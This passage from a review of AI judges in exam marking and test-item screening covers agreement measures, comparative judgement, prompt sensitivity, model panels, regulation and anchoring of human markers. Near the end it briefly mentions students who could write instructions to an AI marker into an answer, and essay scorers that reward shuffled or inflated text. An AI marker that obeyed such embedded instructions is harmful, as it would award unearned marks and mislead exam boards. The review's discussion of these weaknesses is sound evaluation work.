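A QWK of 0.6 would therefore match a human marker's on ELLIPSE but be well below it on ASAP. Researchers can work out these limits only if at least two people have marked the same work, so they can't do so for the routine marks that Corsi and colleagues used or for STAIR-AIG, which had a single expert.

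*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends a measure that allows for this error, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). PRMSE estimates how much of the variation in true scores the AI scores account for, whereas QWK treats every difference from the human mark as the AI's mistake.

### Error, bias and academic judgement

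A marker who misreads a word or enters the wrong number has made an error, and would correct it after another look. A biased marker's scores are repeatedly off in the same direction, for example too low for all informal writing. Two markers have a legitimate difference of academic judgement when they see the same features and apply the same rules properly but weigh the features differently, as the Thai bar examiners did when they disagreed about a missing section number.

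| Cause of an unusual mark | If the same person marks the work again | If several other experts mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The mark usually changes | Most agree on a different mark |
| Bias | The mark stays much the same | Their average differs in the same direction on similar work |
| Legitimate difference | The mark stays much the same | Some support each view |

Marking the work again helps less with an AI judge than with a human one, because machine errors tend to be more systematic, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) notes. In the GCSE benchmark, Fox and colleagues found that the models' errors on English essays had a similar spread, but that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 were the harshest. Constant harshness is easy to find and can be corrected by adding a few marks, but this would not correct a bias against one group of writers. Even a large panel of experts will miss a bias that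 they all share.

Whether an AI judge is wrong to differ from the human mark also depends on its job. Williamson distinguishes systems that predict human marks, replicate them, complement them or improve on them. If a system is meant to predict an examiner's marks, any difference is a failure, even if the examiner was careless. Claiming that a system improves on human marking requires evidence other than those marks.

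### Test items with a known answer

Such evidence is scarce when experts judge whether a test's content is suitable. Beck, who reviewed research on these judgements, found that when experts contradict each other there is almost never a criterion for deciding who is right.

Control items offer one way to tell who is right. In *Are LLMs better expert judges?* (2026), eleven models, a group of psychology students and a group of academic experts rated how relevant each test item was to the construct, meaning what the test was supposed to measure. The researchers included control items that, according to the theory behind the test, had nothing to do with the construct. For example, a question about liking spicy food would be a control item in a questionnaire on exam anxiety. Anyone who rates a control item as relevant is wrong, no matter how many other judges agree.

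Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, identified the irrelevant items very accurately and did better than the human panels. Agreement within each of their AI panels was also near-perfect, but this is less impressive because each panel was one model answering the same question repeatedly. More convincingly, agreement stayed high when the researchers treated individual model instances as separate judges, and these judges identified every control item.

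This is some of the strongest evidence that an AI judge can be right when experts are wrong, but the study's conclusion is that AI ratings should complement human expertise for now. The task was also fairly easy, because the control items had little to do with the construct being measured. A question that seems to test critical thinking but actually tests reading would be much harder to spot. GPT-4 missed nearly all the off-topic questions in the dental study described earlier, though it was an older model and those questions were presumably still about dentistry.

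Relevance is also easier to judge than cultural fit. A judge can compare an item with a definition of the construct, and both fit in a prompt. To judge cultural fit, the judge has to know how local readers will take a phrase. Researchers can't easily write control items for cultural fit, because they would first have to ask local readers which phrases are wrong, and *JuICE* found that even native speakers disagree.

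### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each piece. In the usual model, the chance that piece A beats piece B depends on the gap between their scores, a and b:

Chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if it is one unit ahead, and 95% of the time if it is three units ahead. Good judges will therefore often disagree about close pairs, but disagreement about a pair with a wide gap needs explaining.

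No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, compared AI judges with teachers on about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI judges agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions, which the company says is about as often as two people typically agree. Most disagreements were small. Half involved a gap of 15 points or less, on a scale that runs from roughly 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of about 40. Only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points.

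No More Marking reviewed the big disagreements and asked schools to do the same. After four national assessments, its *Can you find the AI howler?* reported that every big disagreement was a human mistake. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, put most of them down to teachers pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The largest disagreement among the Year 7 to 9 pieces was over a script that was hard to read but turned out to be good once the AI had typed it out. The company had earlier asked a model to mark each piece directly, and that method did produce baffling AI errors.

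These reviews are good evidence that teachers make slips that AI judges avoid, but much weaker evidence that the AI judges' ordinary decisions are right. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't say that reviewers were unaware of which verdict came from the AI. It also compares one teacher's quick decision with an AI score that has little random error because it combines many judgements.

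Large disagreements are a poor place to look for bias. Suppose an AI judge gives every long essay 4 marks too many but is otherwise perfect. If it and a human differ by more than 12 marks, the human must be wrong by more than 8. Reviewers who read only these disagreements would blame the human every time and never discover that the AI overmarks long essays.

The smaller disagreements therefore need reading too. No More Marking thinks the AI was wrong in a few of them, and Christodoulou and Wheadon say that AI still struggles with unusual responses. Eedi's *AI in Education #1* quotes Christodoulou as preferring a model with 80% agreement that ignores length to one with 95% agreement that relies on it. The second model's accuracy would collapse once pupils discovered that it relied on length.

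Comparing scripts may not always be better than marking them one at a time. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods when AI judges assessed replies to hateful posts. One model, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed more closely with people on coherence when it scored replies singly (a kappa of 0.35, against 0.24 for comparisons). *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a summary of Ofqual research, reports that marking and comparative judgement by humans produce very similar rank orders. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, suggest that comparative judgement may work well partly because it combines several people's views of each script.

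Comparison also allows a new kind of bias, because a judge may favour a text for coming first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found severe position bias in two AI judges already in commercial use, although their repeatability was above 0.95. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal this bias.

### What pupils' answers can settle

When experts and an AI judge disagree about a test question, another option is to give the question to pupils. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues tested AI-written questions with both experts and pupils in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*. The questions were in Polish and imitated fourth-grade questions from TIMSS, an international maths and science test. The researchers corrected obvious mistakes and removed duplicates, but otherwise left the questions as the AI wrote them.

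The experts thought many of the AI-written questions were good, but on the whole rated them less suitable than real TIMSS questions. In the field test, pupils answered a mixture of the two kinds. The AI-written questions again did worse overall:

- Many were too easy or too hard for the age group.
- Some had low or negative discrimination, meaning that stronger pupils were hardly more likely, or even less likely, to answer correctly than weaker ones.
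- Some lacked local independence, so that pupils' answers to one question were related to their answers to another even after allowing for ability. Near-duplicate questions can cause this.

The field test found no difference between the two kinds of question in how well the wrong options worked, or in whether equally able pupils from different groups did equally well. The experts' overall preference thus agreed with the pupils' results. But the results can't show whether the particular questions the experts disliked were the ones that failed, because the researchers generated new questions for the field test.

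Pupils' answers are good evidence of a question's difficulty, so they could settle a dispute over whether it is too hard. They can also expose a wrong answer key, because strong pupils will keep choosing a different option. But only someone who knows the subject can confirm which option is right.

Field tests are much less informative about what a question measures. Good readers often do well in science, so a science question that really tests reading may still separate strong pupils from weak ones. A culturally one-sided passage, like the one the STAIR-AIG expert objected to, could also produce normal results if it affected all pupils the same way. An expert who objects on either ground can be right even if the question passes every statistical check.

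### When human evaluations contradict each other

Sometimes an AI judge is compared with two groups of people who disagree. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three studies in which people rated computer-written texts. Two other teams repeated each study, and in every case one repeat matched the original and the other contradicted it.

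Huidrom and Belz gave the same rating tasks to groups of AI judges. All three times, the AI ratings agreed with the original study and the repeat that matched it, not with the repeat that contradicted it. For meeting summaries, the contradictory repeat had correlations of about zero with all the other evaluations, which correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.99. Huidrom and Belz conclude that AI judges can help identify the faulty repeat if they agree strongly with one another and with only one of the conflicting results.

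Their conclusion is a reasonable guide to which study to check first, but it isn't proof. All nine groups of AI judges that rated the meeting summaries drew on the same six models, so the groups were not independent. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), which covers programming assignments, warns that models that agree closely may share biases. The evidence from another of the three studies, on explanations of fact-checks, is also weak because it compared only three text-writing systems, and a correlation based on three points can be very high or very low by chance.

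The repeat of the third study, on basketball summaries, ranked a simple template program best, while the original study and the AI judges ranked it worst. Reversed scoring or raters with different tastes could explain the difference. Checking the original rating forms would be a better way to find out than asking more AI models.

### How to settle a disagreement

The most direct way to settle a disagreement is to have several experts other than the original examiner mark the work again, without seeing either mark or knowing that an AI was involved. If one examiner's random error has a standard deviation of 6 marks, the error in the average of four independent examiners' marks has a standard deviation of 6/√4, or 3 marks. Four examiners could therefore usually settle a 10-mark dispute, but not a 3-mark one.

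The sample should include disagreements of every size, as the long-essay example shows. It should also include work on which the AI and the examiner agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Sorting the results by features such as length, dialect or type of question would then help reveal any bias.

Control items can test for faults that the experts might share. Ordinary seeds don't do this, because their definitive marks are the opinion of senior examiners. A better control for essay marking would be two versions of the same essay, one with a paragraph of essential evidence removed. A judge that doesn't mark the incomplete version lower has made a mistake, whatever the correct mark for the full essay is.

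Results from other tests can show whether a judge's marks are informative across many pupils. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* describes about 23,000 pupils who took a Year 2 writing assessment judged entirely by people and a similar one in Year 3. Year 3 scores from AI judges and from human judges both correlated highly with the Year 2 scores. However, a correlation doesn't show whether a judge gives too narrow a range of scores, and the AI-judged scores had a standard deviation of 39, compared with 46 for the human-judged ones. The two groups of pupils may also have differed, because schools chose their own type of judge. Results from other tests also can't settle a dispute over one script, because a pupil who usually writes well may have written badly that day.

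If the experts who mark the work again still disagree, there may be no single correct mark, and the exam board needs a rule. When two examiners mark the same answer, some boards award the higher mark unless the gap is too large, while others use the senior examiner's mark. No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks* describes a pilot that used a version of the second rule, in which a senior marker could override the AI. Awarding the higher mark favours the student, while using the senior examiner's mark gives one person control of the standard, so a board should decide which it wants before marking starts.

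## Do better instructions or newer models close the gap?

No remedy has closed the gap so far, although several help in particular settings. A well-chosen prompt makes an AI judge noticeably more accurate, but the best prompt for one model or university may work poorly for another. Panels of models help little when their members make the same mistakes. Newer models are improving quickly at tasks with measurable results, but there is much less evidence that they are getting better at judging open-ended work.

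### Twenty-seven prompts for each model

Before choosing prompts for the psychology essays described earlier, the OpRaise project tested 27 prompts on 153 essays, about 50 from each university. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues describe the experiment in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*. They varied three parts of the prompt, with three versions of each.

| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
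|---|---|---|---|
| Marking criteria | None | Short summary of the grade boundaries | Full rubric |
| Information about marks | None | Share of students who get each grade | The same, plus a warning that AI markers bunch their marks |
| Way of deciding | Give a mark directly | Judge content, evidence and clarity separately, then combine | Choose the grade band, then the exact mark |

The 27 prompts cover every combination, so the researchers could measure the effect of each part separately. Testing them on three models made 81 conditions. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the best and worst conditions at each university, in marks out of 100.

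| University | Best condition | Worst condition | Giving everyone the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

At university A, the best condition put 74% of essays in the right degree class and the worst put 48%. Gaps like this are larger than a change of prompt alone would produce. The best and worst conditions always used different models, so part of each gap comes from the choice of model. The researchers also picked the best and worst conditions using the same essays they report on, which, as they acknowledge, makes the best condition look better than it would on new essays.

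The worst conditions did worse than giving every student the average mark. Corsi's team concludes that a bad prompt can destroy the information in an essay, but the error alone doesn't show this. A judge that ranked every essay correctly but marked each one 8 marks too low would also have an error above 6.95, and adding 8 marks to each essay would make its marking perfect. Claude, which produced two of the three worst results, marked harshly overall in the main OpRaise study.

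Even the best conditions improved only modestly on giving everyone the average score, cutting the average squared error by 17% to 29%. OpRaise's QWKs of 0.33 to 0.61, reported earlier, came after a careful search for good prompts.

The models were sensitive to different parts of the prompt. For Gemini, the marking criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy between prompts (95% confidence interval 29% to 78%). The way of deciding accounted for 35% (8% to 60%) for GPT-5.4 and 32% (6% to 56%) for Claude, for which the information about marks accounted for another 24% (3% to 48%). These differences between prompts were small compared with the differences between essays, and the prompt accounted for only 0.4% to 2% of the variation in individual marks. Even so, a prompt that shifts every essay's mark by two or three in the same direction will noticeably raise the error for a whole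 year group.

A good prompt probably works by correcting a model's faults, which differ between models. Telling a model that marks harshly how many students usually get a First may raise its marks, but a model that already gives about the right number of Firsts doesn't need that correction. Local marking conventions also seem to matter. The best condition at university A and the worst at university B both used Gemini with the full rubric, the share of students at each grade and a direct mark. Apart from each university's own rubric and grade shares, they differed only in the warning about bunched marks.

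With about 50 essays per university, some of these reversals may be due to chance, and the wide confidence intervals make the exact percentages unreliable. It is safer to conclude that no recipe has been shown to suit every model than to adopt a particular one.

Other attempts to improve prompts, described in earlier sections, have had mixed results. The five extra rules in *ArguAgent* brought a large gain, and marked examples gave Mathew's team modest gains on some essays. The definitions in *JuICE* helped models find more cultural errors but also led them to report more errors that matched no confirmed error.

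### Does the marking scale matter?

Changing the scale is simpler than rewriting the prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 examples on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The examples came from six public collections and included summaries, answers to open-ended questions and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity, but no student essays. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a shorter scale did not force coarser judgements.

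The average human rating and the average model rating agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale.

This order is odd, because if a shorter range made agreement easier, the 0 to 10 scale should have come second. Its weak result may be due more to a few inconsistent human raters than to the models. Agreement among the six men was 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with 0.904 and 0.898 on the other two, while agreement among the models was slightly higher on that scale than on the others.

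The scale that gave the highest agreement also varied with the task. It was 0 to 10 for open-ended answers and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. The task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for sentence similarity but only 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for open-ended answers, which are closer to student writing. A university that marks out of 100 has little reason to change on this evidence, since agreement on that scale was within 0.013 of the best.

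### Training on past decisions

A model can learn from testing organisations' years of records of which questions their experts accepted and rejected. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) used 52,759 maths and English questions written for American state tests in grades 3 to 11. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them.

A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote two sentences of criticism or praise about each question. The researchers then trained other models to predict rejection from the question's text, from those sentences or from both, and tested them on questions not used in training. The table includes the AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen rejected question a higher probability of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would score 0.50.

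| Method | AUC | Rejected questions caught | Accepted questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own verdict, without training | 0.50 | 17% | 83% |
| Trained on question text | 0.76 | 56% | 82% |
| Trained on critiques | 0.72 | 52% | 82% |
| Trained on both | 0.80 | 64% | 81% |
| Trained on both, maths questions | 0.86 | 77% | 79% |
| Trained on both, English questions | 0.72 | 49% | 83% |

Training clearly helped, since Qwen's judgements without it were no better than guesses. The gain was much larger in maths than in English. The combined model judged 78% of maths questions correctly, while accepting every question would have been correct for roughly 61%. For English, the figures were 73% and roughly 70%. One likely reason for the smaller gain in English is that the models never saw the reading passages, which are often why an English question fails.

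The models seem to have learned the pattern of past decisions more than the reasons for them. Their training labels recorded only whether the programme had accepted or rejected each question, and they saw no answer keys or scoring rubrics, so they could not have learned to check whether a key was right. The combined model was best at catching questions that the programme had dropped because they had no suitable place in an exam (75%), which need not involve any fault in the question. It also tended to give harder questions a higher probability of rejection. Whether a critique was positive or negative had little to do with how it changed the prediction.

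The model's weakness on fairness fits this explanation. It caught only 27% of the questions that experts had rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. Nearly all of these were English questions, and the model also flagged 17% of acceptable English questions, so it could barely tell an unfair question from a sound one. The breakdown by reason for rejection is rough, because only 19% of the rejected questions in the test had a usable explanation on file.

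A pattern is still useful while new questions resemble old ones. It may fail if the programme changes its policy, or if AI-written questions have faults that human writers rarely made. To test whether a model has learned a reason rather than a pattern, one could edit an accepted question so that it breaks a fairness rule, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the model's prediction changes.

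Training may have helped more with the learner essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. The three ordinary AI judges in their main test matched the human rating only 14% to 30% of the time, mostly because they rated the essays too low. Perplexity had trained its Decider model on about 626,000 examples, many of them labelled for other tasks. In the better of two set-ups, the Decider matched the human rating 51% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched each other. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain why it did so well, and any of the models may have seen these public essays and their ratings in training.

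### What a panel can and cannot average out

Suppose a fair mark for an essay is 60, and three models give it 57, 53 and 52. All three take off 6 marks for informal wording, which should not affect the mark. Each also makes an error of its own, of +3, −1 and −2 marks respectively. The average is 54, because the separate errors cancel out but the shared 6-mark error remains. Adding a hundred more models with the same fault would not remove it.

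More generally, if each judge has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, then:

Typical error of the average of n judges = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows the result for judges with a typical error of 8 marks.

| Judges in the panel | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
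| Unlimited | 0 | 6.2 |

When judges share some of their errors, combining them brings only a small gain, most of it from the first few judges. OpRaise's average of three models did only about as well as the best single model at each university. Rao and Callison-Burch took the middle verdict of several judges, and it was never significantly more accurate than the best judge in the panel. They also simulated a system in which a cheap judge decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a second judge. With the cheaper language models as second judges, the gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the cutoff between clear and doubtful cases was chosen in hindsight. Such a system needs a second judge that is right where the first is wrong, and these judges were mostly wrong on the same cases.

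Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with the human raters was 0.853 for the average of their six models' scores and 0.816 for the best single model, GPT-4o. The models' errors must have been partly independent on this test. However, many of its tasks were quite unlike essay marking, so the gain may not carry over.

### Newer and more expensive models

Scores from different studies cannot show whether newer models mark better, because the essays, prompts and human markers also differ. Comparisons within a study are more informative, and the results in earlier sections are mixed. GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on two of Mathew's three sets of essays, and GPT-5.2 did barely better than GPT-4o mini with *ArguAgent*'s better prompt. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly better than GPT-4 at finding socially sensitive problems in survey questions.

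Rao and Callison-Burch replaced each of their cheap judges with a more expensive model from the same company. The expensive models repeated 95% of the most confident errors made by Jev, the model that gives only probabilities, compared with 96% for the cheap judges. When the cheap judges reasoned for longer, they repeated 97%. The comparison doesn't test whether newer models do better, because two of the three expensive models were older than the cheap ones they replaced. It also left out the companies' flagship models.

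### Choosing between research proposals

A test from outside education covers a wider range of models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an expert would prefer. Ten researchers in the field rated AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. In each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, one researcher had rated the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both ratings.

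Ratings from other researchers supported these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. Five successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5, were all statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5's lead is also uncertain. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and with 19 models in the test, one could reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

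The human figure of 77% describes how well experts agree on fairly clear cases after careful work, not how well one expert would do alone on any two proposals. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked through their judgements while the models had no chance to. One of the test's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, though that figure includes preferences they were unsure about.

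Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right about only around a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. A score that far below chance suggests that the model consistently applied a different standard from the researchers'. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' choices. Some models improved, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

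Models have made much faster progress at research decisions that lead to a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them choose experiments, which a separate program carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing for its experiments, and the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Developers can train models on problems like these because the result shows whether a choice was good, whereas an essay mark or a judgement of cultural fit can be checked only against other people's opinions. The *TASTE* researcher who answered readers' objections is unsure how well skill learned on measurable problems will carry over to problems that only people can judge.

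## How should AI judges be used in marking and test design?

At present, an AI judge is most useful as a second reader, with the work checked again when it disagrees with an examiner. It is hardest to justify as the only marker, partly because of its accuracy and partly because a wrong mark does much more harm when no one is likely to notice it.

### Six roles and their mistakes

| Role | What a mistake costs | Who is likely to notice |
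|---|---|---|
| Sole marker | The student keeps a wrong grade, and a systematic fault affects everyone | Students with low marks, if they appeal |
| First marker, with a person reviewing each mark | The same, if the reviewer accepts the mark | The reviewer, if they read closely enough to form their own view |
| Second marker, working separately from the first | An unnecessary third reading, or a worse final mark if the exam board averages the two | Whoever settles the disagreement |
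| Checker of human marks | Examiners waste time on false alarms, and missed errors stand | Examiners notice the false alarms, but only a random check reveals the missed errors |
| Screener of test items | A faulty question reaches pupils, or a good one never does | Pupils' answers expose some faulty questions, but nobody sees how a rejected one would have worked |
| Source of practice feedback | A student works on the wrong thing or misjudges their level | A teacher who reads the feedback, or a student who already knows better |

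Appeals are a poor safeguard against a sole marker's mistakes because students rarely complain about a mark that is too high. If the marker compressed marks toward the middle of the scale, most complaints would come from strong students, and the exam board would hear little about weak work that had passed.

The effect of using an AI as a second marker depends on how the exam board uses its mark. Williamson describes systems that average the human and AI marks, and others that use the AI mark only to decide whether another person should read the work. Averaging carries some of the AI's compression of the mark range into the final mark. Suppose an AI judge gives 60 to an essay worth 60, but its marks change by only 3 for every 10-mark difference in quality, roughly as the OpRaise models' marks did. It would give 63.6 to an essay worth 72. If the examiner correctly gives that essay 72, the average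 is 67.8 and the student misses a First.

A team at the University of Passau tested GPT as an examiner without assuming that the human markers were correct. According to the German science news service idw, GPT and trained correction assistants evaluated the same 300 answers by macroeconomics students. The team judged AI suitable as "a critical second examiner".

Practice feedback has the lowest stakes, but the mark that comes with it can mislead students. When marks are compressed into a narrow range, weak work scores too high, so a student close to failing could conclude that they are safe. Giving comments without a mark avoids this problem. AI feedback can also be too long. In the OpRaise sample, human feedback averaged 100 to 200 words and AI feedback was three to eight times as long, which some focus group participants found off-putting. When human and AI feedback were the same length,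 participants struggled to tell them apart.

For test items, an AI judge works better as an extra check before human review than as a filter that decides which items the reviewers see. It can find duplicates and contradictory answer keys with little effort, but it misses so many other faults that its approval is only weak evidence that an item is sound. It can also help with labelling. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports a study in which teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, from remembering to evaluating. The teachers tended to follow the AI's suggestions, and their labels matched an expert's more often as a result. The model was 95% accurate overall, so following it usually gave the right label, though it was less accurate on questions that required analysis.

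### What the rules allow

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, according to Williamson's January 2026 working paper. Ofqual is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining a mark given by AI.

Close agreement with examiners would not be enough to change this position. An exam board would also need evidence of what influences the AI's marks, whether they are fair to different groups, and how AI marking might change teaching. The paper cites research in which language models trained to score essays gave undeservedly high marks to shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. Students could learn to exploit weaknesses like these.

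The evidence also has to come from the qualification concerned. This is difficult in England, where exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so there are few marked answers to test an AI judge on. Human markers could mark a sample from each new exam, but that would reduce the saving. Ofqual is more encouraging about quality assurance, in which people remain the main markers and AI helps to check their work. It has not settled how much human involvement is enough, or whether experts who only monitor the overall statistics would count.

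AI marking is legal in the European Union but will face extra obligations, because the AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed those obligations. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this includes education. The Act's preamble treats some checking as lower-risk, such as using a system to look for departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern after the teacher has finished marking.

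Some American states have given machines a larger role. When Texas introduced automated scoring of written answers in its state tests in December 2023, it planned to send only about a quarter of the answers to human scorers.

British universities set their own marking rules, but student appeals could limit how they use AI. In England and Wales, the body that reviews student complaints can't overturn a matter of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. If a lecturer merely approved an AI mark, a student could argue that nobody had exercised academic judgement. This argument is untested. In a 2025 case, a student claimed that AI had written their dissertation feedback, but the university denied it and the reviewers gave more weight to the marker's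 account. A university that officially used AI for first marking could not deny it.

### New Zealand's national writing test

New Zealand already relies on AI marks alone for most scripts in one national test. The test assesses a literacy standard that students usually attempt in Year 10, at about 14 or 15. Each student writes two pieces, and each piece receives 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. According to *Embracing AI in student assessments* (Klinkum, 2025), more than 55,000 students took the test in May 2025, and AI marking helped return their results 3.5 weeks sooner than the year before. Klinkum is chief executive of the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the test.

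People still do a lot of marking. In May 2025, NZQA had human markers mark 20,128 students' responses, over 36% of the total, without showing them the AI scores. For the first assessment of 2026, the plan was to mark about 16,500 scripts, or 30%. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, describe how NZQA chose them:

- about 5,500 that the system had flagged for low confidence or a safety concern
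- up to 1,000 with especially low or high AI scores
- about 10,000 close to the pass mark.

This puts human effort where an error matters most. A student who should have passed but failed is likely to be in the last group, whereas a small error in the middle of the pass range changes nothing. Students can also retake the test, which reduces the harm of a wrong result, and faster results give them more time to prepare.

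In the 2026 data, the AI and human totals, out of 16, were within one mark of each other for 84.5% of responses, and the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.87. The sample was chosen for difficult cases, so Dong and Darr warn against applying these figures to the whole test and recommend adding a random sample.

The result is much better than OpRaise's, but NZQA trained its model on human-marked responses to one kind of task and retrains it after each assessment. A university that asks a general-purpose model to mark 87 different assignments has no comparable training data. The investment in training makes sense for a national test that uses the same rubric for tens of thousands of students, but would be hard to justify for a module with 40.

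NZQA has planned pilots of AI for marking some end-of-year exams and for exam development and moderation. Dong and Darr say that each new use would need its own model design and validation. They also question whether the current safeguards would catch a student who copies out the question or the marking criteria, or who writes instructions to the AI into an answer.

### Does seeing an AI mark sway the marker?

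An exam board that wants both speed and human judgement may ask examiners to review AI marks instead of marking from scratch. This risks anchoring, where a person's judgement shifts towards the first number they see.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise that had received 5 out of 10, along with a list showing which of its five answers were right. Either four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8, or only one was, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm, then asked them all what mark the work deserved.

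When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 marks away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 away if they thought an algorithm had. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 marks, the basis for the study's headline figure of a 22% larger error. When the 5 was too generous, the teachers' belief about who or what had given it made no significant difference.

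The difference between the labels is modest. The more striking result is that both groups' average marks were only about halfway from 5 to 8, even though the teachers had a list of the right answers. Anchoring is a likely reason, but the study can't measure it because no teachers marked the work without seeing a 5. Real essays come with no list of right answers, so examiners have less to check a suggested mark against, but they also have more at stake than volunteers in a survey.

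Compressed AI marks are too harsh on the best work, so a reviewer who accepts harsh marks more readily from an AI than from a human will leave the strongest students' marks too low.

The finding also bears on a suggestion by Dong and Darr in the New Zealand review. Because the AI and human scores agreed closely near the pass mark, they suggest that NZQA could mark fewer of those scripts, or replace blind marking with human review of the AI scores. Marking fewer scripts seems safer. Agreement under blind marking is weak evidence of how reviewers would behave once they could see the AI score, and this model already scores slightly lower than people. NZQA also uses the human marks to retrain the model, so if those marks had moved towards the AI's, the model would be trained partly on its own judgements.

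Williamson notes that there is no efficiency gain if an examiner reviews every script properly. Marking in parallel, with neither marker seeing the other's mark, takes as much work but avoids anchoring.

The AI judge also needs to be protected from seeing earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had judges score an answer from 0 to 5, sometimes with a random number below 4 presented as an earlier score. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. Previous scripts can have a similar effect, so *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) recommends marking each script in a separate session.

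### Using AI to check human marks

Suppose examiners have marked 1,000 scripts and seriously mismarked 100 of them. An AI judge marks the same scripts and flags any script where its mark differs greatly from the examiner's, so that another examiner can mark it again.

| | Seriously mismarked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

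Only 70 of the 205 flags (34%) are real errors, so about two-thirds of the re-marking confirms the first examiner's mark. It is still a good use of time, because re-marking 205 randomly chosen scripts would find only about 20 errors. But 30 errors remain among the unflagged scripts, so the exam board can't tell its students that every unflagged script has a sound mark.

Flags are also less likely to be right when examiners make few mistakes, so a checker is less useful to a board with careful examiners. If only 20 of the thousand scripts were mismarked, the same checker would flag 14 of them and 147 correctly marked ones, and just 9% of its flags would be real errors.

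Compression also causes the wrong scripts to be flagged. The next table shows this for the compressing judge from the averaging example, with a flag on any gap of 10 marks or more.

| Essay | Mark it deserves | Examiner's mark | AI mark | Gap | Flagged? |
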